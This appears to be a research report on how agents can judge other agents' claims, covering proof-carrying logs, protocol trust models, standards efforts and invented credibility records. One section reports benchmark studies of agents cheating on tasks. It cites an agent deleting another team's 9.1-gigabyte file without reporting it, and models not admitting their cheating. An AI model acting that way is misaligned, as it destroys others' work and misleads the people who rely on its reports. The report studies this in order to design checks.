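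A log couldn't prove that a promise to deliver by Friday would be kept, because the delivery hasn't happened yet. It could prove that the agent made the promise on Monday, which would help a listener build a record of kept and broken promises. A log also couldn't prove a judgement such as "this is the best machine for a small kitchen". No event settles that judgement, so the listener has to rely on the speaker's record, its own assessment or a second opinion.

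PCM also cannot prove that something didn't happen, because the speaker chooses which records to show. An agent that says it has offered the last machine to nobody else could omit the record of another offer. A proven claim may also matter less than it seems to. For example, a programmer can run a test command with a setting that selects no tests, and the command will still report success.

### What a verified identity is worth

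Knowing for certain which developer made a speaker's model can tell a listener little, as Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* shows. The AI security company launched the tracker in December 2026, and one of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with each version repeated five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a 9.1-gigabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

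Across 20 models, cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The developer's name provides some information, since the seven lowest rates all belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic models. But models from the same developer can differ widely. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs.

We can use the checking rule from the theory section to calculate the value of knowing the snapshot. Suppose the two Google models are equally likely, a check always exposes cheating but carries a loss of 1, and accepting work in which the agent cheated carries a loss of 5. The listener should then check whenever the chance of cheating exceeds 20%.

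| What the listener knows | Chance of cheating | Best action | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google model, snapshot unknown | 35.4% | Check | 1.0 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | Accept | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Check | 1.0 |

Knowing the snapshot lowers the average loss from 1.0 to 0.7. A fingerprint could supply this information even if it were sometimes wrong. When it names Gemini 4 Neon, the listener can skip the check as long as the fingerprint is right more than 78% of the time:

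0.78 × 8.0% + 0.22 × 62.8% = 20%

A cheating rate differs from a rate of false claims because an agent could cheat and admit it. But listeners can't count on an admission. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models about their own attempts to cheat, the models did not consistently acknowledge them, and described the cheating as wrong less than half of the time. Some models may have honestly misunderstood the rules.

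The rate also depends on the task. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports AISI's results from 475 runs per model on hacking exercises. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7 each cheated in 9.1% to 14.1% of runs. These models are older than the leaders in Gray Swan's test, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable, and a listener that used one to predict the other could easily be wrong.

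The same model can behave differently on the same tasks when its instructions change. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises with three versions of the prompt. The overall cheating rate was 33.0% with the ordinary prompt and 8.5% with the strictest one, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant failure, although four models cheated more when told not to. A shop's instructions could change its agent's behaviour in the same way.

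A useful label would therefore name the snapshot and give its measured record on the same kind of task, ideally under the same instructions. The listening agent may not need to see the name. An operator could give it only to the software that decides when to check, as the Sapienza researchers proposed for family names.

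## What protocols and standards documents cover

A specification records what its writers agreed on, but it doesn't show whether the design works. ERC-8004, for example, defines a registry for independent checks of agents' work, but Xiong and colleagues found no working version of it. Specifications are still the best guide to what information agents from different companies will be able to exchange, because an agent can't use a field that other agents never send.

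### Six grounds for trust

Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, compared six grounds on which protocols let one agent trust another:

| Ground | What the listener relies on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | A signed credential, usually from a third party | The issuer may be careless, and the credential can outlast the good behaviour |
| Claim | The agent's description of itself, such as an agent card | Nobody has checked it |
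| Proof | Cryptographic evidence that an action or computation took place as stated | It works only for things that someone can specify and check |
| Stake | A deposit that the agent loses if it misbehaves | Someone has to detect the misbehaviour |
| Reputation | Ratings and past results | Fake ratings distort it, and newcomers have none |
| Constraint | Limits on what the agent is able to do | It reduces the harm from a false claim without making the claim more credible |

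Hu and Rong conclude that no single ground for trust is enough. In the first section's coffee machine example, a payment company's record can prove that the refund went out, but nothing can yet prove that the new machine will arrive on Friday. The shop could put down a deposit that it loses if the machine is late, but somebody would have to establish when the machine arrived. The shop's past deliveries indicate how likely a delay is, but a newly opened shop has none.

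This conclusion comes from comparing protocol designs and earlier research, not from experiments, but the experiments in earlier sections mostly support it. Warranties reduced fake sales without eliminating them, and Proof-Carrying Messages still let through a few false claims.

Existing protocols combine the six grounds in different ways. A2A relies mainly on agents' own descriptions and on the limits each company sets within its own network. AP2, the payments protocol, adds a signed mandate in which the user states what the agent may buy. The mandate proves that the user authorised a purchase, but not that the agent chose well. ERC-8004 adds reputation and allows for proof and stake, but clients may ignore all three.

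Hu and Rong recommend asking for more evidence as the possible harm grows. For a public query, an agent card may be enough. Small, reversible payments call for signed requests and a small deposit. High-stakes actions call for proof every time, though a good reputation can still help an agent get chosen.

When a lot is at stake, that rarely differs in practice from the checking rule in the theory section. The two seem to conflict because the checking rule makes a check unnecessary once a speaker's record is good enough. But if a check costs $2 and accepting a false claim would cost $10,000, the listener should check unless it is at least 99.98% sure the claim is true. Under the counting rule, it would be that sure only after the speaker had made 4,998 true claims and no false ones.

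### Standards work in late 2026

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started a programme on agent standards in February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* warns that companies may be slow to adopt agents if they lack confidence in agents' reliability. The programme covers industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research into agents' security and identity. A related concept paper covers identity and authorisation, according to a summary by the law firm Pillsbury. The announcement doesn't mention records of agents' actions or include a plan to measure how often agents' claims are true.

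The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's basic protocols, divides the subject among several groups. Slides from a July 2026 IETF session on agent communication refer identity to the WIMSE group, authorisation to the OAuth group, and discovery to a proposed group called DAWN. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) describes another group, Web Bot Auth, which is working on cryptographic authentication for automated visitors to websites.

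Some of this work was still at an early stage in July. The IETF (2026) minutes show that the session on agent communication was about forming a working group. At another IETF session, on how agents find each other, one participant argued that the group should define trust first.

Even the word "identity" is ambiguous. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) distinguishes the identity of a piece of software from the identity of one running copy. Gray Swan's cheating rates apply to snapshots of the software, while an odd habit in the AI Village may belong to one copy with its own memory. A listener judging credibility needs to know the snapshot to look up its record, and the copy to distinguish one that has gone wrong from the others.

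The IETF work closest to credibility is a proposal called AUDIT, which aims to let people reconstruct who started an action, on whose authority, and how the permissions changed along the way. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) requested a session in May, but the request's history shows that the IETF declined it on 6 July. AUDIT then got a 90-minute session in November at IETF 127 in San Francisco. The IETF's agenda shows that this was not a working-group meeting and sets aside 40 minutes to discuss what such a group should do.

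*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) is an individual draft, so it has no standing as an IETF standard. It gives the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight and gets a non-cancellable business-class ticket. The user's agent had contacted a booking agency's agent, which contacted an airline's agent, and the user can't tell which of the three was at fault.

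Under the draft, the user's side records the original request, and each agent records what it did and what it delegated. The airline's system records the booking request as it arrived, without relying on an agent's report of it. All the records share an identifier, so an auditor can put them in order and find the step where the request changed from a cheap fare to a business-class one.

The draft covers identity, authority and records of action. It comes close to covering the reliability of claims, and its flight example appears under a heading that mentions "reliability claims", but it aims to establish what happened in one case after it is over. Kühlewind and Birkholz leave using the records during an interaction out of scope, and none of their four record types shows how often an agent's claims are true. They also acknowledge that the design doesn't solve the problem of a service that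 refuses to keep records or operators who all collude.

The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, concentrates on the person who authorises an agent. Its chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, sets out its position in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). He wants every agent to have a verifiable identity and a defined limit on what its user has authorised, and every action to be traceable to a real person who can withdraw that authority. These requirements cover identity, authority and part of what a record of action would contain, but not whether the information an agent gives, such as a delivery date, is correct.

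*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, classifies systems by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may run every agent, several may share a platform with agreed rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. A company has less control in each successive case. The same would be true of credibility records. A company can count its own agents' false claims, and a marketplace can require sellers to keep records, but on the open internet nobody can require them.

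The Australian report is a framework for analysing risk, so it doesn't set a technical standard for identity, authority, records or reliability. It identifies gaps in agent identity standards and multi-agent evaluation, and notes that other controls depend on both.

### Is the reliability of claims the gap?

Several groups are working on identity and authority, and a detailed draft covers records of action. The reliability of claims has received less attention. ERC-8004 has a field for ratings but no common scale. Hu and Rong advise keeping separate reputations for different tasks, giving old results less weight, and reassessing an agent when its model's weights change. The arithmetic in the theory section supports this advice, but it is not yet part of a protocol. Flanagan lists other organisations working on AI standards, including ISO, IEEE and the OpenID Foundation, and one of them may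 be developing something similar.

Agents can already publish scores, but they have no agreed way to state how many claims of a given kind someone has checked and how many of those were true.

AUDIT's records could help measure how often an agent's claims are true. Suppose one record shows that a shop's agent told a customer a refund had been sent, and a payment company's record shows whether it had. One such pair can settle a dispute, and 200 pairs give the share of the agent's refund claims that were true.

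### An example of a credibility record

A shared record would need at least the following fields. All the details and figures in this example are invented:

| Field | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Snapshot | Model M, version of 1 October 2026 |
| Operator | A coffee-machine shop, agent version 3.2 |
| Kind of task | Telling customers that a refund of up to $200 has gone out |
| Number of checked claims | 200, which the checker chose at random |
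| Share found true | 92% (184 claims) |
| Who checked | A payment company, using its own payment records |
| Date | 1 October to 30 November 2026 |
| Expiry | 28 February 2027, or any earlier change to the model or its instructions |

The record names both the snapshot and the operator because a model's behaviour can change a lot with its instructions. The claims are chosen at random because the shop could otherwise pick the true ones. The upper limit of $200 stops the shop from using a record of small refunds to support a claim about a very large refund.

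Before using the record, the buyer's software checks the payment company's signature and the expiry date, and compares the agent's version number with the one the shop has registered, for example through the Agent Name Service. It then applies the counting rule, which gives (184 + 1)/(200 + 2), or 0.92, with a standard deviation of 0.02. That leaves an 8.4% chance that the next refund claim is false.

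Suppose that confirming a refund costs $2, and that a buyer who accepts a false claim of a refund loses the whole amount. For a $180 coffee machine, accepting the claim means an expected loss of about $15, so the software should check. For a $15 spare part, the expected loss is $1.26, so the software should accept the claim. Checking is worthwhile for refunds above about $24.

With no record, the counting rule starts at 0.50, and the dividing line is $4. The record therefore lets the buyer skip the check on refunds between $4 and $24, but makes no difference for the coffee machine. It doesn't help with the promise to deliver by Friday, which needs a separate record.

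If the shop changes its model, the record expires, but the old results may still be useful because the shop's staff and payment system are the same. The buyer's software could count them as ten claims instead of 200. The estimate would then fall to 0.85 and the dividing line to about $13 until new results come in. This could be one way to implement Hu and Rong's proposal for a probationary period after a major update.

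### Open registries or accredited evaluators

An open registry lets anyone publish a record, so no single body can keep an agent out. Hu and Rong warn that relying on a few issuers creates choke points, and that issuers can be negligent or captured. But an open registry also lets in bad records, such as the suspect ratings that the ERC-8004 audit found.

Putting the records on a blockchain doesn't remove the need to trust whoever did the checking. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that an oracle, the component that fetches outside data, can guarantee that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that the report is accurate. Similarly, a registry could guarantee that the payment company published the figure of 92%, but not that the company counted correctly.

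A mixed system seems more promising than either extreme. Anyone could publish records in a common format, and each listener could decide whose records to count. Accreditation would be most useful for work that takes skill to check, such as a software repair. It would be less useful for refunds and deliveries, because payment companies and carriers already see the outcome. To guard against a dishonest log operator, evaluators could register each record with several logs and check that the entries match, as Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest for audit records.

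### Entry costs for newcomers

A single record is cheap to build. A newcomer that makes no false claims needs eight checked claims to reach an estimate of 0.90 under the counting rule and 98 to reach 0.99, which would cost $16 and $196 at $2 per check. But an operator that makes 20 kinds of claim and updates its model every month would pay about $47,000 a year (20 × 12 × $196) to rebuild every record to 0.99 after each update. A large retailer can spread this cost over millions of sales, but a small shop may not be able to afford it.

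Hu and Rong also worry that deposits favour agents with rich owners. They suggest small deposits for low-risk tasks and larger ones as the risk rises. A new version of an agent could also inherit part of its predecessor's record, as in the example above. Small shops that rent the same snapshot could pool their results, but only if they give their agents similar instructions. Otherwise a dishonest shop could benefit from the others' honesty.

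### Privacy

Someone has to look at people's transactions to check claims about them. Flanagan imagines a traveller whose agent is looking for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays within a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Anyone who could link the agent's requests across services might learn all of this.

Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that a public log could hold only a hash of each conversation, and that agents could use different identifiers with different services. They note that even then, a log entry reveals when an interaction took place.

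A credibility record can reveal much less, because a listener needs only the totals. The payment company would have to see what the shop's agent told customers, but it could publish "184 out of 200" without identifying any customers. Outsiders couldn't recheck the total, but a second auditor could do so confidentially, using a random sample.

### Responsibility for a false record

Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents. The obvious party to hold responsible for a credibility record is whoever signed it. But one false refund claim doesn't make the record false, because an agent with a 92% record would be expected to make about eight false claims in every 100.

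If 20 of the next 100 claims were false, bad luck would be a poor explanation. The payment company may have miscounted, or the shop may have changed its agent without telling anyone. Whichever was at fault should answer for the error. A behavioural fingerprint might reveal an undeclared change that a log of version numbers would miss.

Hu and Rong recommend setting penalties for misbehaviour in advance and basing them on faults that others can verify. An evaluator could put down a deposit on the same terms and lose it if a recount gave a clearly different total. This would deter careless counting, but the payment company might then refuse to rate agents unless it could also check for undeclared changes.

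### The agent or its orchestrator

Even an accurate record may not help much if it goes directly to the listening agent, because models often make little use of information about a source's reliability. Ordinary software can apply the checking rule exactly, so an operator could give the record to the orchestrator instead and have it send the agent only an instruction, such as to confirm the refund before replying.

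Two companies' agents don't need a shared orchestrator for this. The buyer's operator can apply the shop's record in its own software, and the shop's operator can do the same with the buyer's. Ordinary software has a harder time recognizing that one sentence in a fluent paragraph is a claim about a refund. A model still has to pick out each claim and match it to the right record, so its mistakes can affect the result.

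There are also reasons to let the agent see the record. The agent may know something the record leaves out, such as that the buyer's bank has already reported the payment. Agents can make better use of scores when someone explains how, as some did in Sarker and colleagues' negotiations. A simulated market could compare the two arrangements by giving the same records to the agents in some runs and only to their orchestrators in others.
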